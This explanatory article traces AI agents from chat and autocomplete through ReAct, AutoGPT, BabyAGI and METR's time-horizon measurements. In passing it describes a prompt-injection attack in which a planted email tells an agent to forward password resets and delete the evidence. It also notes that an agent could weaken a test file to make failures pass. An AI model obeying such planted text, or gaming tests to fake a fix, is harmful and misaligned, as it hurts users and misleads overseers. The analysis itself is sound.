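# From chatbots to AI agents: the product bet of 2023 and 2024 and how developers received it

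## Chat, autocomplete and agents: what changes when a model acts

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained to continue text, chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal and receives the result of each action before choosing the next. An agent asked to fix a bug, for example, might search the project, edit files and run tests until the bug is gone or something stops it. In 2023 and 2024, AI companies bet that agents would overtake the two AI products most people then knew: the chat assistant, which answers one message at a time, and the autocomplete assistant, which suggests the next lines of a program. Software developers built the agents and were also among the first people companies tried to sell them to.

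### Two products in which the person acts

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. The launch post by OpenAI (2022) includes a sample debugging conversation that shows the product's typical division of labour. A user pastes part of a program in the language Go and complains that an error never surfaces. ChatGPT's reply contains a guess that a channel (a pipe between parts of a program) never closes, a line of code to add, and a question about what happens when the user runs the program. The model had no way to run the code itself. Its guess was wrong, because the pasted code already closes the channel, and closing a channel twice crashes a Go program. Only the user could find that out, by trying the fix. OpenAI listed plausible but incorrect answers among the product's limitations, and said the model usually guessed what an unclear request meant when it should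 have asked.

GitHub Copilot put the model inside the code editor. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that hosts much of the world's software, opened a preview in June 2021 and put Copilot on general sale a year later for $10 a month. By then more than 1.2 million developers had tried it, according to GitHub (2022). *Grounded Copilot* (Barke, James and Polikarpova, 2022) describes how 20 programmers used it. When a programmer paused for about a second, a suggestion appeared in grey at the cursor, based on the code and comments before it. Pressing Tab accepted the suggestion, and continuing to type rejected it. Programmers who knew what they wanted glanced at the grey text for a familiar shape and moved on in a fraction of a second. Those who were unsure wrote a request as a comment, compared several alternatives, and ran the code to see what it did.

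Checking suggestions takes time. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) had 21 programmers label videos of their own Copilot sessions, moment by moment. They accepted 34% of the suggestions. Verifying suggestions took up 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity, and writing new code took 14%. The study was small, and 11 of the 21 had never used Copilot before, but it gives context for GitHub's (2023) report that Copilot was producing an average of 46% of its users' code, a figure that leaves out the time they spent reading it.

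In both products the model proposes and the person disposes. No file changes until somebody pastes a reply or presses a key.

### One run of the loop

A language model in an agent still produces only text. It can act because of the scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, which many engineers call a harness. The scaffold gives the model a list of tools, such as "run a command" or "read a file". To use one, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that the scaffold can execute. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows a tool call from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It is a short record with the name of the tool (`shell`), the command to run (`cat README.md`, which displays a file), the folder to run it in and an identifying number. The scaffold runs the command, then adds a second record to the prompt with the same number and the command's output. It sends the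 whole prompt to the model again, and the cycle, called the agent loop, repeats.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in the documentation for its agent toolkit. The user's prompt is "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", a file of login code. The scaffold sends the model this prompt, along with its standing instructions and the list of tools.

| Pass | What the model outputs | What the scaffold does | What the scaffold adds to the prompt |
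|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A tool call to run `npm test` | Runs the tests | A report of three failures |
| 2 | Tool calls to read `auth.ts` and `auth.test.ts` | Opens both files | The contents of both |
| 3 | Tool calls to edit `auth.ts` and rerun `npm test` | Changes the file, runs the tests | A report that all three pass |
| 4 | A sentence reporting the fix, with no tool call | Ends the loop and shows the user the sentence | Nothing |

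Nobody wrote this sequence down in advance. If the first report had shown a missing package, the model would probably have tried to install it on the second pass.

As the last row shows, the loop ends when the model responds without a tool call. This rule does not check whether the job is finished, so builders add cruder limits on the number of passes or on spending. A limit of two passes would have stopped this run just before the edit.

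The prompt gets longer with every pass, which affects both the cost and the reliability of agents. Providers measure text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and charge for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. If the opening prompt has *P* tokens and each pass adds *a* more, then over *n* passes the model reads *nP* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. With an opening prompt of 5,000 tokens and 2,000 more per pass, the model reads 140,000 tokens over ten passes and 1.76 million over forty, so a run four times as long involves more than twelve times the reading. Bolin's answer is caching, which lets the provider reuse its earlier computation as long as the old prompt stays unchanged at the front of the new one. The work then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the run.

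Caching doesn't help with the other limit, the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. When a long run fills it, current scaffolds replace older parts of the history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that instructions the user gave early in the session may be lost.

### The research pattern behind it

Most early language-model agents copied a pattern from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a paper published a few weeks before ChatGPT. The researchers gave PaLM, a large Google language model, one to six worked examples of a task in which a person had written a thought, then an action, then the result (the "observation"). The model continued in the same format on new tasks. To answer questions using Wikipedia, it had three actions: search for a page, look up a phrase on it, and finish with an answer, which ended the run. The researchers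 also capped runs at seven steps on one test and five on another, because they found that more steps didn't help.

On FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, ReAct got 60.9% right, against 56.3% for the same model reasoning step by step from memory. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining passages, it did slightly worse than reasoning from memory, with 27.4% against 29.4%. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, it beat methods trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points. The researchers' inspection by hand of failed HotpotQA answers is more relevant to later agents. Invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures when the model worked from memory and for none of ReAct's. However, ReAct sometimes got stuck repeating the same thought and action, a fault that became familiar to users of AutoGPT, an open-source agent released in spring 2023.

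Why ReAct worked is less certain. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reran this kind of experiment with altered prompts and found that mixing thoughts with actions did not explain the gains. Performance depended instead on how closely the worked examples resembled the task, and even swapping in synonyms hurt it. This seriously weakens ReAct as a theory of how to make models plan, but it matters much less for the loop's practical use, because a model still has to run a test to see the test's output.

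### When nobody approves each step

With Copilot, a developer sees each suggestion before it enters the file. When an agent runs, the first check is an error message or a failed test, and a person reviews the work at the end. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) treats this feedback from the environment as essential and says coding suits agents partly because tests can verify the work. But tests catch only what somebody thought to test. In the example above, the agent could also have made the report come out clean by weakening `auth.test.ts`, and the scaffold would still have ended the run. Errors can also compound, because a misreading on the second pass becomes the premise of the third.

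In the study by Mozannar and colleagues, some programmers using autocomplete accepted suggestions before thinking them through. They later edited 53% of those suggestions, compared with 18% of the ones they had verified before accepting. With agents, checking afterwards becomes the normal way of working.

Agents make costs harder to predict. Copilot's individual users paid a flat monthly price, while an agent's bill depends on how many passes it takes, which nobody knows beforehand. Anthropic's documentation gives about three cents as an example of the final cost for an agent that fixes failing tests. But according to the same page, an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time. Spending can slightly exceed even a set cap, because the scaffold checks it only after each response arrives.

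Responsibility is the least clear of these changes. A programmer who presses Tab has chosen that line of code, but someone who asks an agent to fix the tests has chosen only a goal, and may never have seen the command that deleted the wrong folder. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) argues that people remain accountable, because only a person can answer for an action and learn from it. That seems right, but it leaves users answering for steps they didn't see.

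The usual remedy is to keep a human in the loop, so that a person approves or corrects steps while the agent works. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a manual mode for its coding agent in which the program asks before every file edit and shell command. In recent versions, though, terminal sessions start by default in a mode where a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. The program also saves a copy of each file before changing it, so the user can undo edits. It can't undo changes to a remote database or a live website this way, so it matters more who approved them.

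Users can also wait much longer for an agent than for autocomplete. Copilot's suggestions arrived within a pause in typing, and the programmers in the labelling study spent only 4.2% of their time waiting for them. A large request to an agent can take dozens of tool calls, long enough for the user to go and do something else. Users who must confirm every command have to sit and watch, which removes much of the benefit of delegating, but if they walk away, they return to more changes to review. Most product designs of 2023 and 2024 were attempts to balance these two problems, and developers' complaints tended to be about the balance a product had struck.

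### A word without an agreed meaning

Many of the arguments about agents were partly about what the word "agent" meant. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces the word in AI research back to 1973 and quotes the researchers Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, who warned in 1995 that it might become a "noise term". Companies building on language models later added their own definitions.

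Definitions of "agent" differ on borderline products, such as a program in which a model reads each customer email and sends it to either the refunds desk or technical support. This program counts as an agent in LangChain's *What is an agent?* (2024). Harrison Chase, whose company makes tools for building agents, defines an agent there as a system that uses a language model "to decide the control flow of an application". He concedes that most people don't have such a simple router in mind. Anthropic calls routing a workflow, meaning a system that follows paths laid down in code, and reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process.

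A chat assistant that books a table through a restaurant's website when asked qualifies as an agent under the definition in OpenAI's *Building agents*, which includes systems that are connected to other systems and take action on the user's input. Bent would require more: a lasting effect on the environment, pursuit of a goal over several planned steps, and some record of the state of things that carries over between interactions. One booking made on request probably fails the second requirement.

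Definitions of an agent also differ on independence. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Willison, who once collected 211 definitions from people online, settled in September 2025 on "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", which does not mention independence. A coding tool that asks permission before each edit therefore fits Willison's definition but may not fit OpenAI's. Willison also noted that business people often use "agent" to mean a replacement for a member of staff, an idea he dismissed as science fiction.

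In 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Ng tried to end the argument over which systems are true agents by proposing, in *Welcoming diverse approaches keeps machine learning strong*, that people call systems "agentic" to different degrees. The adjective caught on, but people still disagree about what "agent" means. When LangChain restated its definition in July 2026, Ou (2026) still began *What is an AI agent?* by saying that the answer depends on who you ask, and that vendors use the word for chatbots while researchers use it for autonomous systems.

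## The arguments for and against building agents

In February 2024 Demis Hassabis, head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, called the AI products of the day "passive Q&A systems". He told Wired that agents would feel very different because they could carry out tasks for people, and added that developers would have to be a lot more careful with them (Axios, *Generative AI's next act*). He told Bloomberg that such systems could be ready within one to two years (The Decoder, *Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis says AI agents for complex tasks coming*). In May 2026 he told Axios that "we can see agents really happening now" (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026).

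### From answers to finished work

Proponents of agents wanted software to take over the work that a chat assistant leaves to its user. In May 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described AI's most valuable use as a "super-competent colleague" that would know every email and conversation its user had ever had. In MIT Technology Review's *Sam Altman says helpful agents are poised to become AI's killer function*, he said it would do some tasks immediately and go away to attempt harder ones, returning with questions if it needed to. He called ChatGPT "incredibly dumb" compared with what was coming.

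Two months later OpenAI showed its staff a five-level scale of progress, Bloomberg reported. Level 1 was chatbots. Level 2, "reasoners", would solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate working without tools. Level 3, agents, would spend days acting on a user's behalf. Level 4, "innovators", would help with inventions, and level 5, "organizations", would do the work of a whole organisation. Executives put the company at level 1 and close to level 2. OpenAI already described its approach to agents as "gradual iterative deployment". It was therefore telling employees that models had to reason well before they could be trusted to act for long.

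Andrew Ng thought that letting a model work in a loop could make up for much of its weakness. In *Agentic Design Patterns Part 1*, Ng (2024) compared the usual way of prompting to asking a person to write an essay straight through without backspacing. In an agentic workflow, the model could plan, draft, look things up, read its draft and revise. He said such workflows might drive more progress that year than the next generation of models.

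His evidence came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises that OpenAI published in 2021, each with tests to check the answer. Ng's team collected results from several research groups. GPT-3.5, the older and cheaper model, solved 48.1% of the exercises in one pass, and GPT-4 solved 67.0%. GPT-3.5 in a loop solved as many as 95.1%, a gain of 47 percentage points, compared with 19 from switching to GPT-4.

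The comparison shows that feedback helps a lot on small problems with clear right answers, but it provides little evidence about larger jobs. A HumanEval exercise requires only a single function, and its description often includes examples that a program can run as a check, while a bug in a real project may have no test at all. *In response to Dr. Andrew Ng's letter*, written by a developer, also objected to the cost. It described agents as still research prototypes, and Devin, the coding agent that had just caught the public's attention, as useful but very slow and expensive.

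### The money behind the argument

AI companies also had a financial reason to want agents. Large models cost a great deal to train and run, and a ChatGPT subscription brought in $20 a month. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, estimated in June 2024 that the industry would need about $600 billion a year in revenue to justify its spending. He took the $150 billion a year he expected the chipmaker Nvidia to be earning from data centres by the end of 2024, doubled it to cover buildings and energy, and doubled it again to give the companies selling AI a 50% margin. Chatbots were earning nowhere near that much. Employers do spend that much on wages, though, and AI companies can price an agent that finishes a job against the wages of the person who used to do it.

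Sierra, a customer-service company that Bret Taylor and Clay Bavor launched in early 2024, charged only when its AI fully resolved a customer's case, Taylor told Axios. Bavor said that software which assists human staff makes them 10 to 20% more efficient, whereas full automation could handle 70% of cases. At those rates, a department of 100 people would need 83 to 91 with the assistant and 30 with the agent, or more than 30 if the remaining cases were harder than average, as they probably would be. Sierra said its system for Weight Watchers was already resolving nearly 70% of inquiries, with a satisfaction score of 4.6 out of 5.

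Paying by result moves the risk of failure from the customer to the seller, which is some evidence that Sierra trusted its product. But customer service is an unusually forgiving place to start, because companies have written procedures for it and can pass difficult cases to a person. The money is not proof that agents work either, though it helps explain why companies announced them so early.

### "When somebody shows me one that works"

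By December 2023, many developers were tired of hearing about agents. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google, summed up the mood that month in *The "Normsky" architecture for AI coding agents*, an episode of the AI engineering podcast Latent Space: "I'll believe in agents when somebody shows me one that works." He thought agents looked like a boondoggle. Yegge worked for Sourcegraph, which sold a coding assistant called Cody and had decided not to turn it into an agent.

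The company's co-founder Beyang Liu gave the reasons in the same episode. Sourcegraph had tried running several model requests at once to edit a programmer's file, and wanted people to be able to "fire and forget". The models didn't write working code reliably enough for that, so a person had to check every response, and Sourcegraph narrowed the feature to smaller jobs such as fixing a particular error. Liu compared each call to a model to a roll of the dice. Even for gathering relevant files, he preferred ordinary code search to letting a model decide over several steps what to read, because search was faster and gave the same result every time.

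Liu expected reliable coding systems to work like a strong chess program, which searches through possible moves. A formal search would direct the work, and the language model would only suggest options to examine. Sourcegraph was selling this approach, under a name whose first letter stood for "non-agentic". Liu was right that models need compilers, tests and search tools around them. In the agents that later succeeded, however, the model directed the work and called those tools itself.

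### How errors multiply

Liu's dice illustrate a calculation that developers often repeated in these years. If a task takes *n* steps, each step goes right with probability *p*, and one wrong step ruins the task, then the chance of success is *pⁿ*.

| Chance that each step is right | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
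| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will fail nearly two-thirds of 20-step tasks if any error ruins the task. This compounding error explains why agents could impress people in demonstrations and then disappoint them at work, since a demonstration is short and its makers choose which attempt to show.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more sweeping version of the argument in talks in 2023, applying the formula to the tokens a model writes. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially with length. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right only 37% of the time. LeCun concluded that models that write one token after another were doomed and could not be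 fixed without a major redesign.

Both versions depend on mistakes being permanent, but an agent can often notice one and go back. If it notices a wrong step with probability *d*, undoes it and tries again, the chance *q* that the step ends up right is *p* + (1 − *p*)*dq*, because noticing a mistake puts it back where it started. Solving for *q* gives *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*d*). With *p* at 95% and *d* at 80%, each step ends up right about 99% of the time, and the 20-step task succeeds 81% of the time instead of 36%. The retries add only about 4% to the number of steps. The success rate is 59% if the agent notices half its mistakes and 90% if it notices 90% of them.

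Catching errors can therefore matter as much as avoiding them, which is why a coding agent with a good set of tests can do so much better than the simple formula predicts. LeCun's version of the argument also leaves out error correction, since a model can write that its last line was wrong and correct it. Many steps don't need to be right. A search that finds nothing useful, for example, wastes only a little time and money.

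The improved formula still overestimates an agent's chance of success in some cases. An agent can't undo an email it has sent. A model that misunderstood the task may misunderstand it the same way on the second attempt, as early ReAct agents did when they repeated one action over and over. An agent can also only notice a mistake if something reveals it. Cognition, the company behind Devin, emphasized its agent's ability to correct its own errors in demonstrations, but left open how it fared when no error message appeared.

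### The cost of checking the work

Even when an agent succeeds, the user has to review its work. Mozannar and colleagues found that programmers using Copilot already spent more time verifying suggestions than writing new code, and those suggestions were mostly a few lines long. An agent may change a dozen files, and the programmer, who did not write the changes, can't rely on memory to explain them.

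A rough calculation shows how often an agent must succeed to save a programmer time. Suppose a task would take the programmer *W* minutes, describing it to an agent takes *D* minutes, reviewing the result takes *R* minutes, and the result is usable with probability *s*. If a failed attempt leaves nothing worth keeping, delegating saves time on average only when *s* is greater than (*D* + *R*) / *W*. The agent has to succeed at least 42% of the time on an hour-long task that takes 5 minutes to describe and 20 to review, and 67% of the time on a 15-minute task that takes 5 minutes to describe and 5 to review. Agents are therefore most worthwhile on longer tasks, but they are also least reliable on those tasks because errors compound.

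In the spring of 2024, developers argued about how much time and money agents would save. Some pointed out that an agent could take all day over an hour's task and still be cheap, since there is no salary to pay. Others replied that reviewing bad code is harder than writing good code, and that reviewers have to be paid. They also worried about the state of a project after a thousand changes by agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later ran a randomised trial of experienced developers to test whether AI tools saved them time.

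People can spend less time supervising AI by reviewing less of its output. Paula Goldman, who oversaw ethical use of technology at the software company Salesforce, told Axios that there was a reason the industry called its products copilots and not autopilots. But she also said that Salesforce was moving from a "human in the loop" to a "human at the helm", who might not read each of several hundred similar emails before they went out. That works when the emails are similar and a mistake in one does little harm. In many other cases, Goldman still wanted a person to check each response, because models gave different results for the same prompt.

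### Agents that believe what they read

Simon Willison's main objection to agents is prompt injection, which would be a problem even if agents rarely made mistakes by themselves. He coined the term in September 2022 for an attack in which someone plants text that a model mistakes for instructions from its user. Agents are vulnerable because the scaffold puts the user's request, web pages, files and emails into one prompt, and the model can't reliably tell which parts it should obey and which it should only read.

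In April 2023 Willison described an imaginary assistant with access to its user's email. An attacker sends a message asking the assistant to find any password resets, forward them to the attacker and delete the evidence. A chat assistant summarising this message might produce a strange summary, but an agent with the right tools might carry out the request. Each tool that makes an agent more useful therefore also increases the harm an attacker could do through it.

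Developers are used to tolerating a small rate of random errors, but an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 63%. Willison considered 99% a failing grade in security. Prompt injection is therefore a stronger objection than compounding error to agents that read material from strangers, and a weaker one to agents that work on a company's own code without internet access.

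In a review written at the end of 2024, Willison said that agents still hadn't really happened. He blamed the models' gullibility, asking what use a travel agent would be if it couldn't tell truth from fiction. He also found the word "agent" extremely frustrating, since the people who used it rarely said what they meant. Without an agreed definition, a company could point to a customer-service bot as proof that agents had arrived, while a sceptic could dismiss the same bot because a true agent would work alone for days. Meanwhile, *Agents Ascendant*, a review of 2024 in the newsletter that publishes Ng's letters, listed "agentic" among AI's new buzzwords.

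### Tests that flattered agents

Researchers had trouble even establishing how good agents were. *AI Agents That Matter*, published in July 2024 by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, mainly criticized how the field tested agents. The researchers reran several well-known coding agents on HumanEval, the benchmark in Ng's letter, and compared them with very simple methods. One was to have a model try again whenever its code failed the exercise's examples, and another was to start with a cheap model and switch to a more expensive one after a failure.

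The elaborate agents were no more accurate than the simple methods. Two of them cost over 50% more than trying progressively stronger models, and a third cost over 50 times as much. The papers that introduced the agents had not reported cost as a main result, so readers could easily credit the gains to planning or reflection, even though repeated attempts checked against a test would have done as well. Kapoor and colleagues also found that a leading agent on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites, contained hand-written rules for those sites, including the URL format of user profiles. Such an agent could do well on the benchmark but fail when a website changed its URLs.

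This somewhat weakens the support for Ng's patterns but not for his main result, because the simple methods were loops too. Most of the benefit came from being able to run the code and try again. The finding was less reassuring for buyers, who could not tell from a high score what the agent would cost or how it would do on their own websites.

### Anthropic's middle position

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, published in December 2024, drew on the company's work with dozens of teams building on its models. It reported that the most successful teams used simple patterns and avoided complicated frameworks. It advised developers to start with a single well-written prompt and add steps only when they measurably improved the results, which might mean never building an agent.

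The advice rests on Anthropic's distinction between workflows, which follow steps written in advance, and agents, which choose their own. One workflow might have a model draft an outline, use ordinary code to check it against certain rules, and only then ask for the full text. Another might have one model write a translation and a second criticise it until it is good enough. By this definition, a program that always writes code, then runs the tests, then revises is a workflow, and much of the evidence cited for agents in 2024 was evidence for workflows.

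The distinction is consistent with how errors compound over many steps. A workflow has a known number of steps, and the programmer can put a check after each one, which makes it more likely that a mistake is caught early. But somebody has to know the steps beforehand. Anthropic therefore recommended agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, and warned that agents cost more and can compound their errors. It advised testing them extensively in a closed-off environment and limiting what they can do.

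Much of an agent's reliability can come from outside the model, as Anthropic's own coding agent shows. The model kept getting file locations wrong after it moved out of the project's main folder, until the engineers changed the tool to accept only complete paths. They reported spending more time improving the tools than the overall prompt. A sceptic who measured *p* before that change would have blamed the model for a fault in the tool.

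Anthropic sells access to models and earns money from both workflows and agents, so it could be neutral between them. Its advice was still more cautious than most of what its competitors told customers. In response to Yegge's challenge, it named two kinds of work where it thought agents had proved useful, customer support and coding, and noted that success is fairly easy to recognise in both.

### What the time horizons say about reliability

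METR's time horizons allow a more direct test of the reliability argument. METR pays skilled people to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. An agent then attempts the same tasks, usually six times each. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the human time, and the agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes to do what takes a person two hours.

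When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 50 minutes. *METR measuring AI ability to complete long tasks* reported that the best models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could do some tasks that take experts hours but could reliably complete only those of up to a few minutes. This was 15 months after Yegge's remark and suggests that he had been right about the agents of 2023. The same research found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In the simple formula, doubling the number of steps at the same success rate requires roughly halving the error rate, so models would have been halving their error rate every seven months. METR attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

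Later results also show where the formula goes wrong. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted from METR's report. If every minute of work carried the same independent risk of failure, GPT-5 would have failed about 12% of 25-minute tasks, but it failed 20%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with an even chance on every attempt would succeed six times out of six on only about one task in 64. Much of what looks like bad luck is therefore a fixed limit on which tasks the model can do. Trying again helps only with the mixed third, and users seldom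 know beforehand which kind of task they have.

The horizons kept growing, from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By then METR was running out of long tasks, and plausible values for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

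This record weakens LeCun's claim that only a redesign could help, since the models still write one token after another. The sceptics at Sourcegraph changed their minds. By December 2025 Yegge had returned to Latent Space to advocate coding agents, and he envisioned software that runs many of them in cycles of planning, writing, reviewing and testing. In January 2026 Liu said that agents produced 90% of his code, according to *From Code Search to AI Agents* (2026), a podcast page from the venture capital firm a16z.

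It is less clear how far a horizon on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people often shared METR's graph as a sign that AI would soon replace a large share of office workers. METR rejects that reading. Its tasks are cleaner than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Its human testers also know no more about a project than a new employee would, so a programmer who knows the code could finish much faster. METR doesn't publish a horizon for 99% success, the level that many users would want, because measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

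METR's time horizon estimates are less certain than their trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short.

Figures from inside the AI companies are much lower. OpenAI published a study of its own researchers' use of agents, *Research acceleration* (2026), two days before METR's update. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs its models. If 46% is close enough to half, the horizon on this work is between two and four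 hours, below the 5.3 hours at the bottom of METR's range for Opus 4.6. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the lengths of task that agents complete 80% of the time and finds a wider gap, with METR-style estimates 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived those estimates from the models' scores on a different index, so the multiples are less reliable than OpenAI's own success rates. In both comparisons, agents manage far shorter tasks in real research than on a benchmark.

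The gap is widest where nobody can check an answer automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Kapoor, whose 2024 paper had called for better evaluation, welcomed the open-ended tasks and said the models' failure on them didn't surprise him. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models work from its own office and none met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. On work like this, an agent has no failing test to show that it needs to try again, so it loses its main advantage over the simple formula.

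## AutoGPT and BabyAGI, spring 2023

Many of the agents that developers were tired of hearing about by December 2023 dated from spring 2023. Two free programs, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, let anyone with an OpenAI account and some patience run an agent loop. Both sent prompts to models that OpenAI already sold and repeated the process indefinitely, as Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* explained that April.

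### A prototype and a nickname

On 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Toran Bruce Richards uploaded a program to GitHub under the name Auto-GPT (the project later dropped the hyphen). Richards ran Significant Gravitas, an Edinburgh company that wanted to use video game techniques in other industries, according to Fortune. He told Vice that he thought chatbots fell short because they couldn't refine their own prompts or automate tasks (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023). Two days after the upload, he tweeted that the program could now write and run Python scripts, which allowed it to "recursively debug, develop and self-improve" (reprinted in Gizmodo).

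Yohei Nakajima, a partner at the venture capital firm Untapped Capital, was working on something similar in Seattle. People on Twitter were giving ChatGPT $100 and treating it as a co-founder, a craze called HustleGPT. Nakajima had no time to join in, so he tried to build an AI founder that would run without him. In Arize AI's *What Is BabyAGI?*, an interview from that spring, he recalled that it was about his seventieth AI experiment. When he tweeted the prototype, a friend named Jenny jokingly asked whether he had just built a "baby AGI", short for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. He called his write-up of 28 March "task-driven autonomous agent", but found that name too long and published the code a few days later as BabyAGI. GPT-4 wrote both the code and the write-up, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On AutoGPT*.

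Nakajima cut BabyAGI to 105 lines of code, including the prompts, by removing web search and other tools before he published it. He wanted to show people a framework they could build on. AutoGPT had about 7,300 lines. The first public BabyAGI could write an answer to each of its tasks but could not act on the internet, so it is doubtful whether it was an agent. Other developers, including a team at LangChain, soon made versions that could act on the internet.

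AutoGPT spread much faster than its code improved. The newsletter Changelog Nightly (2023) reported that it had 2,104 GitHub stars on 2 April, 1,509 of them added that day. Know Your Meme put it above 33,000 on 12 April. A day later, *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Han Xiao, 2023) reported that it had gained 44,000 stars in seven days, a period that must have begun some time after the release. Tech Garden (2023) listed it at 67,717 by 15 April, and it passed 100,000 within about a month of the upload.

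Any logged-in GitHub user can star a project to bookmark it, without downloading the program. The counts show that an unusual number of developers noticed AutoGPT and liked the idea, but not how many ran it or finished a task with it. Vibe Agent Making's *AutoGPT Got 100K Stars and Then What?* (2026), a post on the blog of a company that sells audit records for agents, cites a 2024 workshop paper that compared stars with downloads. The correlation was 0.47 for PHP projects, 0.33 for Ruby and 0.14 for JavaScript, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. These figures are only a rough guide because none covers Python, the language AutoGPT and BabyAGI are written in.

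Nakajima said the idea of autonomous agents had caught people's imagination. People quickly realised that BabyAGI couldn't do much, he said, so they looked for something more complete and found AutoGPT.

### What AutoGPT's user saw

AutoGPT ran in a terminal, a text window for typing commands. Users gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. In *Explain Auto-GPT*, a walkthrough of version 0.2.1, doutv named the agent "GPT", described it as "an AI designed to search and analyse information" and entered one goal, to search for news about GPT-4. The suggested examples were more ambitious, such as an agent called Entrepreneur-GPT whose sole aim was to increase its user's net worth.

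The scaffold put these answers at the top of a long prompt. A developer who goes by stevenic posted the full prompt on OpenAI's developer forum under the title *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*. The goals were followed by a warning that the model had about 4,000 words of short-term memory and should save anything important to files immediately, and then by a list of 20 commands.

| Purpose | Commands |
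|---|---|
| The web | Search Google; visit a page with a question to answer |
| Files | Write, read, add to, delete, search |
| Code | Copy a repository, evaluate code, improve code, write tests, run a Python file |
| Helper agents | Start, message, list, delete |
| Everything else | Generate an image, send a tweet, do nothing, declare the task complete |

The model had to reply in a fixed format with one command from this list and several short pieces of text. The program displayed them under the headings Thoughts, Reasoning, Plan, Criticism and Next Action. In doutv's run, a Google search first returned results. The model's "thoughts" were that the results would be useful later, its "reasoning" was that its short-term memory was limited, and its "criticism" was that it shouldn't clutter the file system. The next action was to write a list of links to `gpt4_news.txt`.

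Then the program waited for the user. Typing `y` approved the command, `y -10` approved ten steps in advance, `n` ended the run, and any other text went to the model as feedback. Users could skip these approvals by starting the program with `--continuous`. The developers advised against this in the README, the introduction on the project's front page, because the agent might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorise". An early copy of *Auto-GPT* contains the warning and a request to hear from anyone who got the program to work well in a complex business.

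AutoGPT therefore kept a human in the loop unless its user chose otherwise. The user could interrupt with advice, but the model had no way to ask for it. The prompt contained the rule "No user assistance", and none of the 20 commands let the model ask a question, so it had to guess when it needed to know something about the job.

### Memory in a database

GPT-4's standard context window held 8,000 tokens, about 6,000 words, which a few web pages could fill. To work around this limit, AutoGPT stored text in a vector database. A separate model turned each piece of text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. Before each step, the scaffold looked up the stored texts whose embeddings were closest to that of the current situation and added them to the prompt. AutoGPT could use Pinecone, a commercial service, or Redis, which users could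 run on their own machines.

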